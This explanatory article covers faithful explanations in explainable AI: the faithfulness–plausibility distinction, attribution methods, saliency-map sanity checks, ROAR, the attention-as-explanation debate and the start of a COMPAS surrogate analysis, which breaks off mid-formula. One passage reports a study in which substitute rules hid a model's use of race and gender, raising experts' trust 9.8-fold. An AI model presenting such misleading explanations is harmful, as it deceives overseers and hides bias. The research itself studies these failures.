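# Faithful explanations in explainable AI: model behaviour, model structure and training data

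## What makes an explanation faithful, and what it can be about

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain why a trained system gives its outputs. Engineers choose a general form for the system with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an automatic procedure tunes them until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The resulting system can work well even though its makers cannot tell from the parameters why it refused a loan or marked a scan as suspicious. Research on explaining computer decisions goes back to the decision-support systems of the mid-1970s, according to *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021). Methods have multiplied since, and *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews more than 110 of them for natural language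 processing (NLP) alone. Many of these methods produce explanations that read well but are not necessarily faithful, which is researchers' term for being true of the system.

A trained model is, mathematically, a function. It takes an input *x*, such as the words of an e-mail, and returns an output *f*(*x*), such as a score for how likely the e-mail is to be spam. The model computes this output using internal parts. In a neural network, these are many small units that each combine some numbers and pass one number on. The automatic procedure fitted the model's parameters to a set of examples, called the training set. The model does not use the training set when it handles a new e-mail, but other examples would have produced a different function.

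Suppose a spam filter of this kind sends any message that scores above 0.5 to the junk folder, and it gives a message about a staff raffle a score of 0.95. The raffle's organiser wants to know why, and someone tells her it was because the message contains the word "prize".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

That answer is convincing because most people have seen scam mail about prizes, but it may be false. The filter might give the same 0.95 without the word, because the score depends on the sender's address or a row of exclamation marks. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece that later work often cites, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separate names for being accurate and being convincing. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, where "reasoning" means only the computation that leads from input to output.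 Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show how much faithfulness and plausibility can differ. A complete printout of the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but no audience would find it plausible. If we asked people which words they would rely on themselves, then showed them their own answers as an explanation of the model, they would find it entirely plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model. An odd-looking explanation is just as hard to judge. If an explanation of a film-review classifier gives the highest scores to "the" and "a", the explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may really depend on those words because of an accident in its training set.

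People's approval therefore cannot be a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out users' success at their work as evidence of it. In their deliberately silly example, a system highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, yet all the highlights would be false as accounts of what the model had computed. False explanations can help users in this way whenever their plausibility happens to correlate with the model's accuracy.

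A plausible but unfaithful explanation can be worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that she takes for the model's real grounds. They say this is possibly "the worst-case scenario". A judge with no explanation at least knows that she doesn't know the grounds, and can discount the prediction or ask for more information. The false explanation removes that reason for caution. It can also hide what she would have objected to, as Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) found in an experiment on bail decisions, reported in *How do I fool you?* They built a rule-based model that openly used race and gender, then generated a second set of rules that imitated its decisions but left out both and cited factors such as earlier jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust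 the model when they saw the substitute rules than when they saw the real ones.

That comparison is between a false explanation and the truth. Evidence comparing false explanations with no explanation is more mixed. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people hard science and mathematics problems with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Participants accepted 57.3% of the answers when they saw only the answer, and 66.0% when they also saw an argument for it. A different language model had written the arguments, so they had no connection to how the answers were produced. But the extra acceptance went mostly to correct answers, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3%, in the group without any explanation. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by only about five percentage points (calculated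 from the study's figures), with 25 people in each group. "Worse than none" is best read as a warning about situations like the judge's, in which someone would have looked harder without an explanation.

Users also can't easily protect themselves from misleading explanations. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), a user study of language model responses, participants trusted deliberately misleading explanations less when they ranked several responses side by side. The difference disappeared when they rated one response alone, which is how most people see explanations.

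### Behaviour, structure and training data

One answer to the raffle organiser is "Because it contains 'prize'". An engineer could reply that a certain internal unit responds to the word and raises the score, and someone else could point to the scam emails about prizes in the training set. These answers are compatible because the first concerns the model's behaviour, the second its structure and the third its training data. Each calls for a different intervention, which is a deliberate change made to see what follows.

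| Kind of explanation | Claim about the raffle message | What the tester changes | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of behaviour | It contains the word "prize" | The message: take the word out | The score falls |
| Explanation of structure | One internal unit responds to "prize" and raises the score | The unit: hold its output at the level it has on ordinary mail | The score falls, although the message is the same |
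| Explanation by training data | The training set contained scam mails about prizes | The training set: remove those mails and train again | The new filter gives the message a lower score |

All of the claims in the table can be true at once, but none follows from another. A unit may respond strongly to "prize" even if no later part of the network uses its output. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded grammatical features, such as tense and number, that were irrelevant to the task, and conclude that a model doesn't necessarily use what it encodes. To find out whether the network uses the unit, a tester therefore has to change it as well as observe it. Likewise, the filter may depend on "prize" for a reason other than the scam mails someone picked out. Perhaps the word rarely occurs in the training set's legitimate mail, and would count against a message even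 if those scams were removed.

The research behind the three kinds of explanation grew up in separate communities with separate vocabularies. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that much of it is the same work done three times, and they put it into one notation. An input *x* has *d* features *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, which may be words or pixels. The model has *m* components *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, which may be single units or whole layers. The training set has *n* examples *x*⁽¹⁾, *x*⁽²⁾ and so on. An attribution method takes one output *f*(*x*) and spreads the responsibility for it over one of these collections:

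- feature attribution gives each feature a score φᵢ(*x*);
- component attribution gives each component a score γₖ(*x*);
- data attribution gives each training example a score ψⱼ(*x*).

The methods for computing φ, γ and ψ are very similar. The most direct is perturbation, which means removing or altering the item and recording the change in the output. For a picture, this can mean covering a patch with a grey square. For a component, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one, then restore a single component's clean value in the corrupted run and measure how much of the original output comes back. For a training example, the equivalent is leave-one-out retraining, which trains the model again without that example.

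Removing one item at a time can miss items that have the same effect. Suppose the filter flags any message that contains "prize" or "winner", and the raffle message contains both. Removing either word alone changes nothing, so both score zero, although together they are the entire reason for the flag. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, solves this by adding each item to every possible subset of the others and averaging the changes. Adding "prize" before "winner" gets the message flagged, while adding it after "winner" changes nothing, so each word scores one half. Researchers have applied the formula to features, components and training examples. For *n* training examples, it requires retraining the model on each of 2ⁿ subsets.

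Some methods save computation by estimating the effect of a change without making it. Some use gradients, which measure how steeply the output would respond to a tiny change in a pixel or in a unit's activity. For training data, the influence function uses the same kind of calculation to approximate leave-one-out retraining, under mathematical assumptions that neural networks do not generally meet. Other methods fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs over many altered inputs (LIME), many subsets of the training set (Datamodels) or many combinations of disabled components (COAR), and use the weights as scores. All these scores are predictions about interventions and still need to be tested. Zhang and colleagues call this test counterfactual evaluation, and concede that it often requires too much computation to be practical.

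They also report the opposing view, that the fields have separate aims and best practices and have benefited from developing separately. This view has some merit, because the tests use the same arithmetic but compare different things. Removing a word from the message leaves the filter unchanged, whereas retraining produces a second filter, and two training runs can differ simply because they started from different random numbers. A lower score after retraining is therefore evidence about the first filter only if the drop is larger than this random variation. Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on a single kind of attribution, because feature scores may not reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute even when an analysis of its components finds units that encode a biased pattern.

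### Three assumptions behind the tests

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can read a model's reasoning process from its parameters in terms that an explanation could match, even though the parameters are open to inspection. There is also no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg looked at the tests that researchers run and asked what someone must believe for those tests to make sense. They found three assumptions, which they describe without endorsing them.

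The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, there are two ways to disprove faithfulness. A method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. If an explanation can make decisions itself, as a short list of if-then rules can, it is unfaithful if its decisions differ from the model's. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and used to explain it, and its fidelity is how often the two give the same output. When an explanation cannot make decisions, a person can try to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, without access to the model. The person's success rate measures simulatability.

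Taken literally, the assumption is false. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which all produce the same ordered list by quite different steps. Two filters could likewise agree on every message but differ inside, and a method for explaining structure would fail the test if it correctly described the difference. This is less of a problem for explanations of behaviour, which concern only how outputs depend on inputs. Even so, Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still mislead, because features in real data correlate. For example, a set of rules that leaves out race can reproduce the decisions of a model that uses it, if race can be inferred from other features.

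The *prediction assumption*, which compares two inputs rather than two models, is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. So a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for nearly identical inputs that get nearly the same output. To test for this, researchers alter an image too slightly to change the model's decision and check whether the explanation changes. Lyu and colleagues advise against using this as a test of faithfulness. Given two photographs of a cat that differ only in fur length, a classifier could rely on body shape in one and ear shape in the other, and an explanation that changed between them would then be accurate. A further problem with text is that words are discrete, so no change is imperceptibly small.

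The *linearity assumption* has two parts: some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and their contributions are independent of each other. If that holds, a heat map (feature scores shown as colours over a text or picture) can be faithful under certain circumstances, and there is an obvious way to show that a given one is not. Erase the parts with the highest scores, and the output ought to change; erase those with the lowest, and it ought to stay. Researchers often use a pair of measures for this. Write *s* for the model's score and *R* for the words that the explanation singles out. Then

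comprehensiveness = *s*(whole message) − *s*(message without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(whole message) − *s*(*R* alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a sufficiency figure near zero. If deleting "prize" lowers the raffle message's score from 0.95 to 0.40, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If "prize" alone scores 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05, the drop from 0.95. Both figures are evidence that the explanation is faithful.

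The weak point is the assumption that parts of the input act independently. Suppose a message contains both "prize" and "winner", either of which triggers the filter, and the explanation cites only "prize". Deleting "prize" changes nothing, so the explanation fails on comprehensiveness with a score of zero, but "prize" alone is enough for a flag, so its sufficiency is perfect. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, which is a practical problem when a lender has to state its reasons for refusing credit. Erasing words may also leave a sentence unlike anything in the training set, and its score may drop for that reason alone.

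Failing one of these tests counts against an explanation, to the extent that the test's underlying assumption holds, but passing shows only that the explanation meets a necessary condition for faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues stress this asymmetry for several families of tests. Confidence in an explanation grows with the number of different tests it passes, provided that it could have failed each one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this condition explicit, noting that a check that cannot refute an explanation will pass almost anything.

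### Faithful to what degree

Jacovi and Goldberg, who call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", observed that by these standards researchers were refuting one method after another and would go on doing so forever. An explanation that people can understand is an approximation of the model, and an approximation loses information. There are more ways for the model to arrive at an output than there are short explanations, so on some inputs the explanation won't match what the model does, and a determined critic will find those inputs. If one counterexample is enough to call a method unfaithful, every method that produces such explanations will be judged unfaithful.

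Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for its intended use, though they leave it to others to define a formal measure. One way is to grade faithfulness by model and task, since a method may work for judging the sentiment of film reviews but fail for question answering. Another is to grade it by region of the input space. For example, word scores might describe the spam filter well on short, plain messages but badly on long newsletters, and an administrator who knew this could rely on them for the short messages.

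For explanations of structure, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) supplies a family of graded measures of faithfulness. The user chooses which interventions count, how to compare their results with the explanation, and how to combine those comparisons. As an example of a demanding case, the paper gives a set of inputs on which safety requires a perfectly faithful explanation. One measure in use is interchange intervention accuracy, which Asiaee (2026) lists as a graded metric of faithfulness in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. The tester copies the internal state of one part of the model from a run on one input into a run on another, and counts how often the output matches the explanation's prediction. For explanations in words, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes measuring how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions of the model's answers to related questions.

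The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because every measure is a proxy that relies on assumptions. Grading faithfulness, rather than judging it yes or no, also adds a risk, because a grade is usually an average and can hide important failures. An explanation of the filter that holds for 95 messages in 100 may be wrong about the five that someone urgently needed.

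### The user's mental model

A mental model is what a person believes about how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Merry and colleagues treat explaining a system as sharing such a model with a particular audience, in a language the audience understands and for a purpose the audience has.

Faithfulness matters because people apply an explanation to cases beyond the one that prompted it. The raffle organiser who has been told that the word "prize" sent her message to junk will write "award" next year and expect the message to arrive. If the score actually depended on her address, the message will go to junk again. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) reviews prior work which found that persuasive explanations can give people mental models that lead them to rely on a system too much or trust it too little. Researchers have studied how such beliefs form and harden in people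 who use a music recommender over several days.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the faithfulness of explanations directly. In the experiment, 200 people saw artificial line charts that a simulated AI sorted into two classes according to one stretch of the curve. A highlight marked the stretch supposedly responsible, and it overlapped the true one by 100, 85, 70 or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 new charts. The 70% and 55% groups predicted worse than the 100% group. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and lowering the overlap from 70% to 55% did not make predictions any worse. More correct explanations therefore did improve people's understanding, though not proportionally, and even with fully correct highlights only some participants did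 much better than chance. A few participants predicted the decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

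## Heat maps over images and text that looked right but failed tests

In the line-chart experiment, the researchers knew which stretch of each curve decided its class, so they could measure exactly how far off a highlight was. Nobody knows the equivalent for a network trained on a million photographs. Designers of heat maps for such networks often relied on visual appeal instead, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their tests, and others from 2018 and 2019, showed that a heat map could look right and still reveal little about the model. The results are now historical, but researchers still use the same tests on new methods.

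### Saliency maps

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture, *x*, and returns a score for each class it can name. A saliency map is a heat map of how much each pixel counted towards one of those scores. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*(*x*)/∂*x*,

where *S* is the score for the chosen class. To compute it for a photograph of a junco, a small North American bird, a program runs the photograph through the network to get the junco score. It then works backwards from the score, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus, until it has a number for every pixel. That number is the rate at which the junco score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. In a common style of display the program drops the minus signs, so that a pixel with a strong effect in either direction shows up bright.

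For a linear model such as *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), which describes the model completely. A deep network's gradient differs from picture to picture and describes only how tiny changes to that picture would affect the score. A feature that decides the answer can still have a gradient close to zero if the score has levelled off, so that a little more or less of the feature makes no difference.

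The map describes behaviour, and shows only that the junco score is most sensitive to small changes in the bright pixels. But someone who sees the outline of a bird light up will probably conclude that the network called the picture a junco because of those pixels.

### Replacing what the model learned

A saliency method computes its map from an image and a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if the map explains what the network learned, it should change when that learning is removed. They tested this by removing the learning in two ways.

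In one test, the researchers replaced a network's weights (its parameters) with random numbers. They started with the layers nearest the output of Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and worked down in 17 steps until no trained weights were left. After each step they recomputed the map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. In the other test, they shuffled the labels in a training set of handwritten digits or clothing pictures, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network on the result. Such a network can only memorise. It got more than 95% of its training examples right but did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

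The table gives the main results for the gradient map and some of its variants.

| Method | How it makes the map | With random weights | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | As above | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backprop | Drops negative values on the way back through the layers | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |
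| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the picture, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Outline stays visible, signs are scrambled | Outline stays visible, signs change |

Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backprop map, also hardly changed when the weights were random. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. People could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, and the maps were also similar on measures that ignored the signs of the pixel values. But when the signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map (1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated) fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, a large change that the usual display hides.

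A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method draws the same heat map for it as for a trained network, the map must come from the photograph or the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example: if an explanation stays the same after someone randomly assigns diagnoses to CT scans, it never explained how scans relate to diagnoses. They allow that such a map might still be informative about the architecture, but it is no use for finding out what a network has learned or for debugging it.

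To explain why these maps look sensible, Adebayo and colleagues compared them with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses no trained model. The two looked strikingly similar, for two reasons. First, methods such as integrated gradients multiply by the picture itself. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the result is zero across the background whatever the gradient is, so the digit's shape remains visible. Second, convolutional networks slide one small filter across the whole picture. In a one-layer version with a 3-by-3 filter, each position has a unit that is either on or off, and the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are on. Across a patch of even sky that pattern stays the same, so the gradient is constant. At the outline of a bird the pattern changes and so does the gradient,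 even when the filter's numbers are random.

People would also look to an object's outline for the reason behind a model's output. A radiologist who sees that guided backprop has neatly traced a tumour may conclude that the diagnosis depended on the tumour, even though guided backprop might have produced much the same tracing from an untrained network.

Here too, a pass proves little. A program that printed fresh random noise for every network would pass, because its maps would always change. A method that fails on some images can also pass on others. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes an experiment with pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, in which one network was trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backprop highlighted whichever object determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random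 network, so it passed on these tasks, as did the plain gradient. This shows that guided backprop's maps can depend on training. It may have failed on photographs of a single object because they contain little else to highlight. The failure still matters for a map of one bird, since that map would have looked the same without any training.

### Removing pixels and training again

Even a map that depends on training may highlight the wrong pixels. One way to check is to erase the highlighted pixels and see whether the network starts to make mistakes, much as the comprehensiveness score does for words. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this check can badly mislead. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant value, the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell from 76.68%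 to 0.5% on ImageNet. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was therefore still there, and the original network had failed because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

Researchers call such pictures out-of-distribution inputs, and a network's output on them gives little evidence of which parts of a normal picture it relies on. When pixels are simply erased, almost any ranking of them looks good. In an artificial problem with 16 features, only four of them informative, Hooker and colleagues found that accuracy fell quickly even when they erased the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones.

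Their remedy was remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every picture in the training set and the test set.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

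Lower accuracy indicates a better map, because a good map picks out pixels that are hard to do without. The researchers also removed pixels chosen at random and pixels chosen by an edge filter. Neither method uses the network, so any real explanation should beat both. The full study tested 18 ways of making maps on three photograph collections, which required 540 altered datasets. On ImageNet, with 90% of the pixels removed, the retrained networks performed as follows.

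| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backprop | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41% |

Removing the pixels that the three standard methods ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal, but in their table guided backprop does slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels are removed. The two methods that did far better, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, both start with 15 maps, each made from a noisy copy of the same picture. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared maps, and VarGrad takes the variance across the maps.

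The gradient map failed this benchmark even though the same kind of map had passed the randomisation tests. This is possible because a map can depend on the weights without ranking the pixels usefully. Part of the failure also came from the benchmark ranking pixels by signed value, which treated those with strongly negative values as the least important. When the researchers squared the values first, the three standard methods did slightly better than random, which is still a poor result for methods that people use to explain decisions.

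A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose the spam filter relies only on "prize", but the scam messages in its training set nearly always contain "winner" as well. An explanation that cites "prize" is faithful. If we delete "prize" from every message and retrain, though, the new filter will learn to use "winner" and do just as well, so ROAR will give this faithful explanation a low score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original. They also acknowledge that when information is duplicated, a good ranking can go undetected until every copy is removed, which is partly why they measured at several levels of removal. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

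*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) weakens that defence. It compared two ways of removing pixels that both ignore the network. On a collection of bird photographs, with 90% of each picture removed, accuracy was 61.95% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 5.33% when they formed one random rectangle. A scattered pixel usually has a neighbour of nearly the same colour, so removing it loses little information, but a rectangle can remove the whole bird. ROAR therefore gives better scores to maps whose bright pixels clump together, even if the clumps have nothing to do with the network.

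Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps. Blurring uses no information about the network, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, it cannot make a map more informative about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD, a variant of the benchmark, had the same fault. An earlier sign of this appeared in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where smoothing the paper's own maps brought their ROAR results up to those of GradCAM.

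The bias also casts doubt on the results of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the methods that scored best on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods spread their removals more thinly. Some of their large advantage may come from the shape of the removed regions, though these experiments don't show how much. ROAR measures how much information about the labels a set of maps removes from a collection of pictures, which is only indirect evidence of what one particular network uses.

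### Attention weights in text classifiers

In language processing, the same hopes and doubts concerned attention weights. The classifiers in question read a text with a recurrent network, which processes the words in order and produces a list of numbers *h*ₜ, called a hidden state, for the word at each position *t*. An attention module scores the hidden states and converts the scores into weights αₜ that are positive and add up to 1. The classifier then computes a weighted average and turns it into an output:

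*h*_α = Σₜ αₜ*h*ₜ  and  *ŷ* = σ(θ · *h*_α)

Here θ stands for the learned parameters, and σ is a function that maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. An attention heat map shades each word by its weight. People usually read it as a claim about behaviour, that the heavily shaded words are responsible for the output.

The attention weight on a word doesn't necessarily show how much that word mattered, because the weight applies to a hidden state, and the hidden state at one word can carry information from every other word in the text. Attention weights still look more trustworthy than a saliency map because the model uses them to compute its output, while a saliency map is made afterwards.

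In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) describe a classifier that scored a film review 0.01, which is strongly negative. The review concluded "what a waste of time", and "waste" had a heavy attention weight. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights, so that "was" received the emphasis instead. The output was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words typically changed the output by only 0.006.

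They ran both interventions on datasets that included film reviews, news, hospital records and question answering. For the shuffles, they took the median change over 100 random orders for each text. The targeted search looked for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, it found weights that were almost as different as they could be. Attention weights also agreed only weakly with other measures of importance. On film reviews, their average rank correlation with gradients was 0.37, and on a set of newsgroup posts it was about 0.1.

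Two exceptions help to explain the result. In hospital records of patients whom the classifier labelled diabetic, a few words clearly indicated the diagnosis, and moving the attention off them changed the output a lot. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one, in which each hidden state depends only on its own word, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. The problem seems to arise largely because the recurrent network mixes information from different words. If the hidden state at "was" contains the meaning of the whole sentence, a classifier can get its answer from that state almost as well as from the one at "waste".

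Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this counterexample proves less than it appears to. They objected first that no model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them and searched for a new set separately for each text. Reviews in the film dataset average 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the demand that an explanation be the only one possible, arguing that attention offers one explanation and that the existence of another doesn't make it false.

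To support this, they ran an experiment that forced the classifier to give every word equal weight. On two news datasets, performance barely fell (on one, from 0.964 to 0.960 by the F1 score, for which 1 is perfect). When a model performs equally well without its attention module, the weights are not a good candidate for an explanation, so these datasets could not settle the dispute. They also retrained the classifier from eight different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. For some of the hospital records, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights no longer looked unusual.

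Next they trained a complete rival model to imitate the original's outputs while keeping its attention weights as different as possible across all texts. They succeeded on all four datasets, though they could not make the weights differ as much as Jain and Wallace had by treating each text separately. Finally they tested the weights in a simple model that processes each word without its neighbours. On film reviews this model scored 0.905 with the original classifier's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and only 0.700 with the rival's. The original weights, unlike most of the rival's, were concentrated on words that are informative on their own. On one of the hospital datasets, however, the rival's weights worked just as well.

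Attention weights still carry some information despite the counterexample, since they were useful to the simple model. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered weights in trained classifiers and reached a similar middle position, that attention gives a noisy and undependable indication of what influences a model's output. Someone who reads the heat map as "the output was negative because of 'waste'" expects the output to change when the weight on "waste" is moved to other words, and often it doesn't. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this much. They say that the rival models should concern anyone who looks to attention for the one true account of a decision, but that attention may still serve people who want only a plausible one. Their reply defends the plausibility of attention maps, along with a weak degree of faithfulness.

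The attention experiments also reverse the logic of the randomisation tests. Adebayo and colleagues changed the model to see whether the saliency map would change, since a map that stayed the same could not be about what the model had learned. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights instead. If the output stayed the same, it did not depend on that particular set of weights. Their test is possible only because the model uses attention weights to compute its output. A saliency map is produced after the classifier's output, so altering the map would not affect it.

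### Newer methods and language models

Newer attribution methods have a mixed record on the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret. Randomising its layers one after another produced maps very different from the originals. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees", but the test doesn't establish this, because a map of random noise would also change. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a partial failure by SplitLRP, one of its new methods, whose maps were insensitive to the weights in the last three layers of VGG16, an older classifier. The paper puts this down to gradients that grow out of control as they pass back through the network. It uses the test only as one diagnostic among others because of the test's known shortcomings.

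The methods also often disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as whether a missing feature is replaced with a black pixel, an average one or a blurred patch. Two maps can therefore differ because they measure different things, and a map is hard to test when those choices aren't reported.

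*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea of randomisation beyond heat maps to language models. The title refers to a neuroscience study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions using the standard statistics of the time. In the paper's version, researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity, to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe did better than chance, although the model had learned nothing. A probe's success on a trained model is therefore weak evidence unless the probe does clearly better than it would on a random copy. The paper recommends this comparison for interpretability methods generally, but calls it a low bar.

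Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* found different attention maps with the same output, while *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that a language model's attention maps could be nearly the same when its outputs differed. Researchers told the model not to use a certain word, then compared the cases where it complied with those where it used the word anyway. Among the prompts that produced most of the failures, the words "Do not" received an average attention weight of 0.006 in both cases. The forbidden word received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. Because the weights were so similar, low attention to "Do not" doesn't explain why the model broke the instruction, though someone who looked only at a failure might conclude that it does. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal, which shows where information could flow but not whether the model used it.

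Attention maps are still used as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, and presents the sentences to which it gives the most attention weight as an explanation. The paper cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument in support, and tests the explanation by removing those sentences and checking whether the prediction changes. This is a better test than asking whether the sentences look relevant. But unless the classifier was also trained on cases with sentences missing, its prediction may change because the shortened case is unfamiliar, as ResNet-50's did with damaged photographs.

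One way around this is to train the model on inputs with missing parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model built by Guide Labs, where Adebayo now works as a researcher. During training, the model learns to restore randomly masked words. A tester can then mask a word and watch the output without training a second model, which would answer the main objections to both plain erasure and ROAR. The developers make this claim about their own design, and it concerns only whether the test is fair. Training also masks words at random, whereas a tester would mask the highest-scoring words together, so the most informative deletions may still be the least familiar to the model.

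## Explaining a recidivism score with a simpler model

All the tests of heat maps so far require the network or the means to train another like it. Outsiders who want to explain a commercial system often have neither, but they may have records of its inputs and outputs. They can fit a surrogate to those records and treat it as an explanation. Journalists did this in 2016 with COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Their surrogate seemed to show that the score depends on race, but researchers have disputed that interpretation.

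COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its owner, Northpointe, based it on sociological research rather than modern machine learning, but outsiders cannot see the calculation, so they face much the same problem as with a neural network. The software takes up to 137 answers, some from the defendant and some from criminal records, and returns scores from 1 to 10 for several risks, including any new offence and a violent one. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Race is not one of the questions, according to ProPublica, the news organisation that carried out the investigation.

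### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, where judges use COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. It then matched the scores with court and jail records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 of these defendants, which predicts whether someone received a medium or high score rather than a low one. A regression of this kind adds up weighted facts about a person to get the logarithm of the odds:

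log-odds = −1.526 + 0.477 (if black) + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) + 0.269 × (number of prior offences) + …

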